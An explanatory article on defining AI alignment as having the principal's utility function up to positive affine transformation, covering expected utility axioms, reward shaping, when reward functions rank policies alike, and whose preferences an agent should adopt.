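# Alignment as Having the Same Utility Function as the Principal

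## What does it mean to define alignment as having the same utility function?

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial agents that pursue what the people they act for actually want. Researchers use the word "aligned" in several senses, and the strictest comes from decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. On this definition, an agent is aligned with a person when it has that person's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number measuring how desirable the person finds it. The agent makes its choices using the same numbers, apart from differences of scale that don't change any decision. Much of the theory predates AI alignment and comes from economics, where researchers have long studied when to leave a decision to somebody else.

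When a homeowner hires an estate agent to sell her house, she is the principal and he is the agent, the person who acts on her behalf. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) lists this pair with the car owner and the mechanic, and the shareholders and the chief executive, as examples of the same problem, which is that the two parties may want different things. The owner wants a good price and does not want to wait all year. The estate agent wants his commission, and a quick sale at a slightly lower price costs him very little of it. If he cared about exactly what she cares about, in the same proportions, she could leave the sale to him without worrying about his motives, though she might still worry about his competence. Making "in the same proportions" precise requires some formal machinery.

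### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The owner prefers one option to another when she finds the first more desirable. Many of her options have uncertain results. Decision theorists call any option that yields various outcomes with known probabilities a lottery, so turning down an offer in the hope of a better one counts as a lottery.

Suppose she ranks three possible outcomes from worst to best: no sale, a quick sale at a modest price, and a sale at the full price. The ranking alone does not show how far apart they are. To find out, we can offer her a gamble between the full price and no sale, and ask what chance of the full price would make the gamble exactly as good as a guaranteed modest sale. If she answers three quarters, and we set no sale at 0 and the full price at 1, the modest sale gets 0.75. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* works through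 the same construction with three holiday destinations, and traces it to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

These numbers are called utilities, and the rule that assigns them to outcomes is called a utility function. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. For the owner, a 60 per cent chance of the full price, with no sale otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.6. This is less than the utility of the modest offer, so she does better to take the offer.

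Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions, the axioms of their theory, will weigh gambles in this way.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A. Someone who breaks this rule may pay to trade her way round a circle and end up where she started, only poorer.
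- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A, whatever C is and whatever the odds.

One objection to continuity is that nobody would risk their life for £10 at any odds. Stefánsson replies in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, and so accept a tiny chance of death for £10. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates independence with coin flips. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin that gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin with the same chance of heads that gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Real people often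 violate the axioms, especially independence.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, in the sense that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Under the theorem, u is also unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that any other function v representing the same preferences equals au + b, where a is positive. For example, the owner is indifferent between the modest sale and a three-quarters chance of the full price, so the modest sale's value under v must also be three quarters of the way from the worst outcome's value to the best outcome's. The same argument fixes the value of every other outcome in between. Only the values of the two end points are free, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in where zero lies and how big a degree is.

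### Choices that unfold in steps

The owner faces a single choice, but most artificial agents act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation they face next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback), illustrates the model with a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office.

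The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its base to recharge. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and each change of state has a fixed probability. Every step yields a numerical reward, which is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot.

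A policy is a rule for which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards along one course of events, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9 per step, if the robot finds two cans, recharges, and then finds two more, the return is 2 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.62. If it searches on a low battery instead of recharging, runs flat, and finds two cans after the rescue, the return is 2 − 2.7 + 1.62 = 0.92. The policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by their expected return, which is used because chance affects which course of events a policy leads to.

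The return is itself a utility function over whole courses of events, and a reward function is a compact way of writing it one step at a time. Not every such utility function can be written this way. Bowling and colleagues applied the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to entire histories of observations and actions. If preferences satisfy the theorem's four axioms, each history has a utility, and the reward for a step can always be defined as the increase in utility that the step brings. But that reward may depend on everything that happened before. Bowling and colleagues proved that for the reward to depend on the latest step alone, preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, and this factor is the same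 for every pair of histories. The utility of a history is then u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), the reward for the first step plus the discounted utility of the rest.

An office manager who wanted exactly one can, and thought two as bad as none, would break the fifth axiom. Adding a can at the start of a history improves it if it contains no cans, but makes it worse if it already contains one. The same added step therefore reverses the manager's ranking of the two histories, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do. A modeller can usually fix this by adding a record of what is already in the bin to the state. Still, a definition of alignment in terms of reward functions covers only principals whose wishes can be broken down into steps under some workable description of the states.

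### The definition

Let u be the principal's utility function and v the agent's, over the same outcomes. The agent is aligned with the principal when v = au + b for some numbers a > 0 and b. We can call this relation utility equivalence.

An agent can meet this condition even if none of its numbers match the principal's. An estate agent who puts the three outcomes of the house sale at 1, 4 and 5 is aligned with an owner who puts them at 0, 0.75 and 1, since his function is 4u + 1, where u is the owner's. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat utilities and rewards as a kind of notation. A value of 4.3 has no meaning by itself, and two utility functions mean the same when they refer to the same preference ordering, much as an active sentence and its passive version report the same event. The agent also doesn't have to care as intensely as the principal does, because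 expected utility theory has no common unit for comparing the strength of two people's wishes.

Utility equivalence covers attitudes to risk as well as tastes, so an agent can rank outcomes exactly as the principal does and still fail the condition. For example, an estate agent might assign a utility of 0 to no sale, 0.25 to the modest price and 1 to the full price, while the owner assigns 0, 0.75 and 1. If the alternative to the modest price is an even chance of the full price or no sale, that gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 for both of them. The owner would therefore accept the modest price, but the agent would refuse it. Stefánsson's example of risk aversion is a person who turns down an even gamble between winning and losing £5,000, because each further pound adds less utility than the one before. An agent that wanted money for her but valued every pound equally would be indifferent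 to that gamble, and so would not be aligned with her.

An agent's reward function matches the principal's when both rank all policies in the same order by expected return. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the exact condition for a fixed environment and discount factor. The two functions may differ only by a positive multiple, by potential-based shaping (bonuses that, from a given starting state, add up to the same total whatever the agent does), and by shifts of reward among an action's possible next states that leave its average unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) connects this condition to the first version of the definition by showing that positive scaling, combined with shaping that has the same potential in every initial state, amounts to an affine transformation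 of the return. The formula au + b therefore applies here too, but to whole courses of events instead of single outcomes.

The appeal of the definition rests on simple algebra. For any option X, the expected value of v is a times the expected value of u, plus b. Since a is positive, any option with the highest expected v also has the highest expected u. An agent with the principal's beliefs, the same options and unlimited power to calculate will therefore choose as she would if she could calculate as well, except that the two may choose differently between options she ranks as equal. This holds for every decision, including those that neither of them foresaw, and it is hard to think of a list of instructions that would cover as much.

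Economists have mostly studied the opposite case, in which the agent's aims differ from the principal's and she has to steer him with a contract. *The Linguistic Blind Spot* cites a result from Laffont and Martimort: if the agent has no private information, a contract can make him do exactly what the principal would have done herself, even when their objectives conflict. Problems arise when she cannot observe what the agent knows or does. Under utility equivalence, she has much less to fear from hidden actions, because the agent has no reason to use them against her. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on AI and delegation, similarly finds no direct alignment problem when the principal and agent have the same goals and the relationship between goals and actions is clear and perfectly known. Shared goals may not be enough if that relationship is uncertain.

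### From Wiener's warning to explicit statements

The worry behind the definition dates back at least to *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which imagines a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared the factory to the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", tales in which magic carries out a wish to the letter. He warned that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He did not say how to tell when two purposes are the same.

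Forty years later Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to find the reward function that someone's behaviour optimises, given measurements of that behaviour over time. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that how accurate the answer must be depends on its use. A machine that only has to imitate a person can use any reward function that helps it do so. If the aim is to learn what the person wants, the inferred function must capture her true preferences as faithfully as possible, which is close to requiring utility equivalence. Behaviour may not be enough to meet that standard, because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour.

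Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the shared utility function into the problem, which they defined as a game where the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, although the robot does not know at the start what that reward is. They also explained why this definition might suit machines even though it would be hopeless for employees, who have desires of their own. In AI, they argued, misalignment comes entirely from the gap in information between principal and agent, because if we could characterise the correct reward function, we could program it in. That is a fair description of a robot whose designers write down a reward function for its software to maximise, but it assumes that the machine will end up with exactly the objective its designers correctly stated.

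Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) give an explicit form of the definition in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, which studies settings where several people each delegate their choices to a machine. They require any measure of alignment to count a principal and an agent as perfectly aligned if and only if they have identical preferences over lotteries, which means their utility functions are positive affine transformations of each other. Their own measure shifts and rescales each utility function to a standard form, then uses the distance between the results to score alignment from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. They treat capability separately. A self-driving car that takes the motorway when its passenger prefers the beachfront road has an alignment problem, while a car that cannot work out the best route has a capability problem.

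*ARCANE* (2025), a paper on teams of AI agents that serve a stakeholder, gives a more recent and weaker definition. It calls a system functionally aligned when the system's proxy, the objective it pursues in place of the true one, ranks outcomes in the same order as the stakeholder's utility function. This is enough for an agent that can choose its outcome directly, but not when outcomes depend on chance, because the estate agent who gambled away the modest offer would pass this test.

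Many people use "aligned" even more loosely, for an agent that tries to do what its principal wants or one that merely behaves acceptably. Having the same utility function depends on what the agent ultimately wants, so neither is enough to establish it. For example, a hired agent with quite different goals can try to do what its principal wants in order to get paid.

One objection to the definition is that it asks too much. A person whose preferences break the axioms has no utility function to match, a group may not have one either, and ordinary delegation works without a match. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that people use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and rely on doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like, because the competence outweighs the difference in values. Another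 objection is that the definition guarantees too little. The one line of algebra assumed an agent with the principal's beliefs and options and no limit on calculation. If the estate agent has exactly the owner's utility function but wrongly believes that a full-price buyer is 90 per cent certain, he will turn down the offer she would have taken.

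## When do two utility or reward functions express the same objective?

Under the formula v = au + b, the agent's utilities may differ from the principal's in any way that never affects a decision. Which differences matter depends on the choices the agent faces. An agent that chooses only among guaranteed outcomes can have utilities less like its principal's than one that gambles on her behalf. When an agent acts over many steps in an environment it only partly controls, some differences between reward functions look large but are harmless, while others have no visible effect until the environment changes.

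### Ranking outcomes

Suppose first that every action has only one possible outcome. Then only the ranking of outcomes matters. Under a simple definition, the agent is aligned if it ranks outcome y at least as high as outcome x whenever the principal does. If u is the principal's utility function and v is the agent's, this means that u(x) ≤ u(y) implies v(x) ≤ v(y) for every pair of outcomes.

An agent that is indifferent to everything passes this test, because "at least as high" includes ties. If v gives every outcome the value 0, then v(x) ≤ v(y) for every pair, whatever the principal wants. The agent may therefore be indifferent where the principal has a strong preference, and might well choose the worst outcome available. The definition is also stricter than it needs to be. If the principal is indifferent between x and y, the condition applies in both directions and forces the agent to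 be indifferent too, although she wouldn't mind which one it preferred.

Replacing ≤ with < on both sides fixes both problems. The agent must then strictly prefer whatever the principal strictly prefers, but it can rank outcomes she is indifferent between in any way. If the agent must also be indifferent wherever she is, the two functions put all outcomes in the same order, which is ordinal sameness. The agent's function can then be any strictly increasing function of the principal's. For example, squaring utilities of 0, 0.4 and 1 gives 0, 0.16 and 1, which preserves their order.

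### Ranking lotteries

The estate agent who gambled away the modest offer shared the owner's ranking but not her attitude to risk. Such a difference can leave the principal worse off. For example, a principal might value three outcomes at 0, 0.4 and 1, while the agent values them at 0, 0.95 and 1. An even chance of the best or the worst outcome is worth 0.5 to both, so the principal would choose the gamble over the middle outcome, but the agent will choose the middle outcome. On the principal's scale, the expected value of the agent's choice is 0.1 lower, a tenth of the distance between the worst outcome and the best.

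The principal wants to gamble whenever the chance of the best outcome is above 40 per cent, but the agent refuses until it is above 95 per cent. Between those thresholds, the better the gamble, the more expected utility she loses when the agent refuses it. At 94 per cent, she loses 0.54.

Cardinal sameness, also called utility equivalence, means that the two functions rank all lotteries alike. Skalse and Abate describe a way to picture the objectives that still count as different under this definition. A utility function over three outcomes is a point in three-dimensional space. Subtracting a constant so that the worst outcome gets 0 leaves only two numbers, and rescaling so that the point lies at distance 1 from the origin leaves a position on a circle. Each position represents a different objective, with opposite objectives at opposite positions and complete indifference at the centre.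 The principal's utilities of 0, 0.4 and 1 and the agent's of 0, 0.95 and 1 lie about 22 degrees apart on this circle.

The picture also explains why comparing the raw numbers is a bad test. Multiplying the principal's function by a thousand changes the numbers greatly without changing their meaning. Scaled down to 0, 0.004 and 0.01, her function is very close to 0, −0.004 and −0.01, which reverses every preference she has. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore remove such irrelevant differences before measuring a numerical distance between reward functions.

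The difference between ordinal and cardinal sameness matters when developers learn a reward function by asking people which of two pieces of behaviour is better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* points out that flawless answers carry only ordinal information, which is not enough when chance affects the results. A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more, provided that she errs more often when the options are close. In the standard model, a judge who picks the better option 73 per cent of the time when it is better by one unit of reward will pick it 88 per cent of the time when it is better by two, so her error rate shows how much better it is. But this requires unlimited data and a judge whose mistakes follow the model exactly.

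### Ranking policies

An agent that acts in steps chooses a policy. Its reward function might match the principal's in how it ranks all policies, or only in which policies it ranks highest.

Two reward functions can agree on the best action but rank the others differently. Suppose the principal's rewards for three actions are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the agent's are 1, 0 and 0.5. Both functions make the first action optimal, so the agent does what the principal wants as long as that action is available and the agent can find it. If something blocks the first action, the agent takes the third, which the principal ranks last. The same can happen with nothing blocked if the learning process falls short of the optimum. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* gives this as a reason to preserve the whole policy ordering, since practical algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find the best policy.

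Agreement about the optimum is a very weak condition. Skalse and Abate state exactly what it allows. The new value of each state can be any number. The new rewards must make every action that was optimal worth exactly that number, counting the discounted value of the next state, and every other action worth less, by any amount. Rewards of 1, 0.99 and −1000 for three actions therefore have the same optimal policy as rewards of 1, −1000 and 0.99. An agent with one of these reward functions that chose its second-best action could do enormous harm to a principal with the other.

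They also proved that the two conditions differ in every environment except those with a single state and two actions. In that case, a policy is just the probability of choosing one action over the other, so knowing which action is better, or that they tie, is enough to rank every policy. In every other environment, some reward functions have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently.

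In a one-shot decision, a random policy is a lottery over the actions, so two reward functions that rank all such policies the same way must be related by v = au + b, as before. Over several steps, reward functions can differ in more ways and still rank policies the same way, because a change in reward at one step can offset a change at another.

### Bonuses that cancel

Engineers often add small rewards along the way to help a system learn faster, a practice called reward shaping. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm tried it on a simulated bicycle, rewarding the system for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. The system learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

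Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the bicycle example to a line of states with a prize of 100 at the end. Every step loses 1, and every step towards the goal earns an extra 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 in total and a step back loses 1, so an agent can earn 1 per round trip by moving back and forth forever. Without discounting, these earnings eventually exceed the prize.

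The cure is to charge the system for leaving a good position as well as paying it for reaching one. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. On Klassen's line, suppose the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. An agent that steps forward and then back gains 3 and loses 3, so its total reward for the round trip is −2, the same as with no bonus.

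The general argument takes one line of algebra. Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, and so does every later pair, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the path never ends and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0. If the path ends, giving the end state a potential of 0 removes that term. Either way, the return of every path from s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot affect because it is already at s₀. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force in physics, such as gravity, where the energy needed to move an object depends on where it starts and finishes, not on the route.

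A short chain of states with a discount factor of 0.9 shows the cancellation. In s₀, the agent can stop, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, or go, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to s₁. The next step from s₁ gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Stopping has a return of 5, and going has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

With potentials of 2 for s₀, 8 for s₁ and 0 for the end state, stopping gives a reward of 5 + 0 − 2 = 3. Going gives 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 5.2, and the next step gives 10 + 0 − 8 = 2, for a return of 5.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 7. Both returns drop by 2, the potential of s₀, so going is still better by 4. The last column of the table uses potentials of 9, 10 and 0, the best return available from each state.

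| | Original | Potentials 2, 8, 0 | Potentials 9, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for stopping at s₀ | 5 | 3 | −4 |
| Reward for going to s₁ | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Reward for the step from s₁ | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Return from stopping | 5 | 3 | −4 |
| Return from going | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Rewards of 5, 0 and 10 express the same objective as rewards of −4, 0 and 0 for an agent that plans to the end, though few people would guess so from the numbers. An agent that looked only one step ahead would stop under the original rewards and go under either shaped version. In the last column, every correct step has a reward of 0, and the one mistake has a reward of −4, which is exactly the return it loses. Klassen notes that this choice of potential makes learning easy. A designer who knew the best return from every state would not need to train the agent, so in practice people use rough estimates, such as minus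 the distance to the goal.

The potential of the end state can change which action the agent prefers. If it were 50 instead of 0, stopping would return 5 + 45 − 2 = 48, and going would return 9 + 40.5 − 2 = 47.5. The agent would now stop, because stopping collects the final bonus one step sooner.

Shaping can also change which starting state looks better. The best original return is 9 from s₀ and 10 from s₁, so s₁ is better. Under the potentials 2, 8 and 0, these returns become 7 and 2, so s₀ looks better. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, because the agent does not choose where it starts. But a principal who used the shaped rewards to decide where to put the agent would wrongly choose s₀. More generally, according to *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), shaping in tasks without an end preserves preferences between two probability distributions over courses of events if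 and only if both have the same distribution of starting states.

### What is safe when the environment is unknown

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential-based shaping and proved that adding it to a reward function never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. They also proved that any other kind of bonus may lead the agent to a suboptimal policy, unless the designer can assume something about how actions lead to results.

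Here is a rough argument that only potential-based shaping is safe in every environment. Suppose a bonus adds up to different totals along two paths from the same state. Some environment could offer the agent a choice between those two paths, and some reward function could make them almost equally good without the bonus, so the bonus would determine which path is better. A bonus that is safe in every environment must therefore have the same total, C(s), along every path from s. That total is the first bonus plus the discounted total from the next state, so the first bonus must equal C(s) − γC(s′). This is potential-based shaping with Φ = −C.

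A designer usually knows something about the environment, such as that a robot cannot jump from one corner of a grid to the other. Jenner and colleagues therefore dropped the assumption of complete ignorance and let the designer rule out certain transitions in advance. They proved that potential-based shaping remains the only safe bonus as long as the remaining transitions satisfy one condition. If a state could lead to either of two next states, there must be one action that could lead to the first and a different action that could lead to the second, so that the agent can control which one it reaches in some possible environment.

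The theorem concerns bonuses that must be safe to add to any reward function. Doubling a reward function is the same as adding a bonus equal to the function itself. That bonus is harmless here but could be harmful if added to a different reward function. Multiplying by a positive number is therefore a separate kind of harmless change, and it doesn't contradict the theorem.

Shaping also preserves the ranking of suboptimal policies. Klassen observes that shaping lowers the expected return from s by Φ(s) under every policy, so the whole ordering stays the same. An agent that can't find or can't use the best policy needs this ordering to choose among the others.

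Many current systems revise their bonuses during training, as estimates improve or familiar states lose their novelty. The bonuses still cancel if the designer handles the revision properly. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the form that preserves optimal policies in every environment. It adds the updated potential when the agent arrives in a state and, when the agent leaves, subtracts the potential that applied when it arrived. The review also points out that these guarantees cover a bonus added to a task reward that remains in place, whereas a reward model trained on human feedback usually replaces the task reward. Nothing in shaping theory implies that the replacement expresses the same objective.

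### What else is safe when the environment is known

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can also allow redistribution over next states, which moves reward among an action's possible results without changing the probability-weighted average reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that the only changes that preserve the policy ordering are redistribution, potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and combinations of these.

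A delivery robot can take a slow road or a shortcut that leads to the front door or the back door with equal probability. Its principal's utility function assigns 10 to a front-door delivery and 0 to a back-door delivery, and the robot's reward function assigns the reverse. Both assign 4 to the slow road. The shortcut has an expected value of 5 under each function, so both rank it above the slow road and rank every random mixture of the two routes in the same order. By the standard of the policy ordering, the two functions match perfectly, even though they rank the two doors in opposite order.

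Counting transitions helps explain why only these differences are harmless. Each policy has an expected count for each transition, with later occurrences discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for its transition. A change in the rewards that adds the same amount to this sum for every policy cannot affect how the policies are ranked.

Two constraints limit how a policy can change the counts. Once the agent has chosen an action in a state, the environment fixes what share of the time each next state follows, so moving reward between those next states doesn't change any policy's expected total if the action's expected reward stays the same. The agent also can't leave a state without having started or arrived there, so the discounted number of departures from s equals the probability of starting in s plus γ times the discounted number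 of arrivals. Subtracting Φ(s) from the reward for each departure and adding γΦ(s) for each arrival therefore changes the total by the same amount under every policy. Policies can vary the counts in all other ways, so any other change to the rewards will alter the ranking of some policies, unless it only multiplies the rewards by a positive constant.

Together, these freedoms mean that an agent's reward function could look nothing like the principal's and still rank every policy as she does. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Redistribution leaves only the average for each state and action, which makes 40 numbers. Shaping removes one more for each state, leaving 30, and multiplying all of these by the same positive constant doesn't change the ranking.

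### Why a match can fail somewhere else

Redistribution preserves an average that depends on the probabilities, so two reward functions that agreed can disagree when the probabilities change. Suppose somebody moves a gate, and the shortcut now leads to the front door nine times in ten. Neither reward function has changed, but the principal values the shortcut at 9 and the robot values it at 1. The robot therefore takes the slow road, which is worth 4 to the principal.

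Impossible events are a more worrying case. A transition with probability 0 contributes nothing to any average, so redistribution can give it any reward. The robot's reward function might assign a million points to driving into the neighbour's pond, but as long as a fence makes this impossible, the robot's reward function ranks policies the same way as the principal's. No test inside the fence would reveal the difference, because it doesn't affect any policy's average reward.

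A small change in probabilities can do as much damage as a large one. If the robot's function gives −495 for the front door and 505 for the back, its average is 5 when the doors are equally likely, as before. If the chance of reaching the front door rises to 51 per cent, the robot's average falls to −5, while the principal's rises slightly to 5.1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* proves more generally that if two environments differ in their transition probabilities, a reward function that matches the true one in the first can have any average in the second. Skalse and Abate add that a difference in a single state can make perfectly matched reward functions almost perfectly opposed.

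These are worst cases, and the example needed rewards of about 500 to reverse an average of 5. If both of the robot's rewards were between 0 and 10, a shift of one percentage point could change the average by at most 0.1. Reward functions with modest values should therefore still work fairly well after slight changes in the environment. But the condition on the policy ordering doesn't limit the size of the rewards, and moving the gate caused problems even without extreme numbers.

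Letting the reward depend only on the state and action rules out redistribution, because each action then has only one number, but shaping can still make that number depend on the environment. In the chain with potentials 2, 8 and 0, the shaped reward for going was 5.2 because going led to s₁. If someone records the 5.2 without the destination, the agent will keep using it even after the way to s₁ closes and going instead ends the episode with no reward for the principal. The principal would then prefer to stop, for a reward of 5, but the agent compares 5.2 for going with 3 for stopping, and goes. If the record had included the destination, the shaping formula would have given 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 for going, and the agent would have stopped.

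This resolves an apparent contradiction in the literature. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping is harmless under any dynamics. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that a shaped reward function can stop producing the right policy when the dynamics change, and warns that methods which infer rewards from behaviour may well recover a shaped one. Both are right if the theorem is applied to bonuses that depend on the state the agent actually reaches, and the warning to bonuses tied to the action that led to that state under the old dynamics.

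Changing the discount factor can also break a match. The shaped rewards in the chain use a discount factor of 0.9. An agent with a discount factor of 0.4 would stop under the original rewards, since 5 is more than 0.4 × 10 = 4, but go under the shaped rewards, since 5.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 6 is more than 3. Skalse and Abate proved that if a match tolerates arbitrary shaping, any change in the discount factor, however small, can break it, except in environments where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

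A match that does not depend on the environment requires more than agreement about policies. Skalse and Abate consider two reward functions that agree on every lottery over whole courses of events with the same starting state, including lotteries that no policy in the actual environment could produce. They proved that such functions can differ only by potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive number, so redistribution is no longer allowed. This is cardinal sameness applied to courses of events instead of single outcomes, and it rules out both the robot that prefers the back door and the robot with plans for the pond.

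It is even slightly stricter than agreement about policies in every possible environment. Suppose an environment has two states, and only one action, taken in one of those states, earns any reward. The principal's function gives 1 if the agent then stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to the other, while the agent's function gives 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving. Whatever the transition probabilities, a policy's value under each function is a positive number times how often the policy takes that action, so the two functions always rank policies the same way. They still rank staying and moving differently, but this can't affect the choice of policy, because chance alone decides which happens after the action. A principal who cares only about what her agent does could therefore accept the difference.

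The world can also be modelled as one large environment, in which the moved gate and the broken fence are further states. Agreement about policies in that environment would cover them, since redistribution would have to preserve the right average in each state separately. But designers can observe an agent only in the part of the world where they test it, with the gates and fences that happen to be there, and a reward function that ranks every policy correctly in that part may rank them differently in the rest.

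## Should the agent copy the principal's utility function or pursue the principal's welfare?

The formula v = au + b assumes that an outcome means the same thing to both parties. This is true of "The house sells at the full price" but not of "I get some coffee", and much of what people want takes the second form. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised the difficulty in passing. A robot that watches its owner in the morning can infer from her behaviour that she values coffee, but if it adopts her reward function as its own, it will want coffee for itself. They considered this flaw obvious and easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of optimising reward for the human. That objective solves the coffee problem but leaves open whether the robot should go by what she prefers or by what is good for her.

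### Whom a preference is about

Suppose Ana owns a robot, and her utility function assigns 1 to "I have coffee" and 0 to "I have no coffee". If an engineer copies this function into the robot word for word, "I" in the copy refers to the robot. When only one cup is left, Ana and the robot compete for it because their functions have the same wording.

Philosophers distinguish three kinds of desire. A desire de dicto is a desire that some statement be true, such as that nobody goes hungry. A desire de re is about a particular person or thing, however one describes it. A desire de se is about oneself, thought of as "I". Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argued that de se desires do not reduce to desires about what the world is like. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which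 god he is. Both want the world to be exactly as it is. If one of them also came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire, but it would not be a desire about what the world is like.

Lewis thought that decision theory could accommodate this with very little change. It would give a utility u(w, x) to each pair of a possible world w and somebody x in it, rather than to each world alone. He found nearly the same idea in Quine, who considered a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. If a world contains two such cats, one on a roof and one in the dog's jaws, the cat can't simply want or fear that world, because it wants to be the cat on the roof and fears being the one in the dog's jaws.

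In this notation, u(w, x) is 1 if x has coffee in w. Ana ranks worlds by u(w, Ana), and the robot with the copied lines ranks them by u(w, robot). Engineers could give a robot at least four different objectives on the strength of her taste for coffee:

- The literal copy keeps Ana's words, so the robot wants coffee for itself. This is a desire de se.
- The translated copy replaces "I" with Ana, so the robot wants Ana to have coffee. This is a desire de re, about her in particular.
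- The satisfier wants Ana to get whatever she prefers. The objective is about her, but it is de dicto about the drink, because it covers anything that fits the description "what Ana prefers".
- The carer wants Ana's life to go well, whether or not she prefers the things that would make it do so.

| | One cup is left and Ana wants it | Ana knows coffee is bad for her heart and still wants it | The robot could talk Ana into preferring hot water |
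|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copy | Takes the cup | Takes the cup | Has no reason to, unless it frees the coffee for itself |
| Translated copy | Gives her the cup | Gives her the cup | Does not, since she would go without coffee |
| Satisfier | Gives her the cup | Gives her the cup | May do so if hot water is easier to supply |
| Carer | Gives her the cup if it does her good | Withholds it if the harm outweighs the pleasure | Does so if she would be better off |

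The literal copy is sometimes the right one to build. Ana would rather not tell lies. A robot with a literal copy of this preference would refuse to lie, which is probably what she wants from it. If the preference is translated into a wish that Ana tell no lies, the robot might lie to her customers so that she doesn't have to. A complete translation of her preferences would include how she feels about robots lying on her behalf, but an engineer who translates them one at a time could easily miss this.

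A translated copy must also keep referring to the right person. A manufacturer can't write "Ana" into every robot, so it will be tempted to write "my owner", which still contains a form of "I". That phrase refers to whoever owns the robot, so if Ana sells hers to Ben, it stops referring to her.

Describing a person's belief or desire using their correct name can still misrepresent what they have in mind. *De Dicto and De Se Reference Matters for Alignment* gives the example of Jamal, who says "I am the president of the United States" and may believe that he is Joe Biden. A program that records this as a belief about someone called Jamal gets it wrong. This kind of error matters less for desires. Lewis borrows from John Perry the case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library who wants to find his way out but doesn't know that he is Lingens. A robot that wants Lingens to get out would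 serve him well, though he wouldn't recognise the preference as his own.

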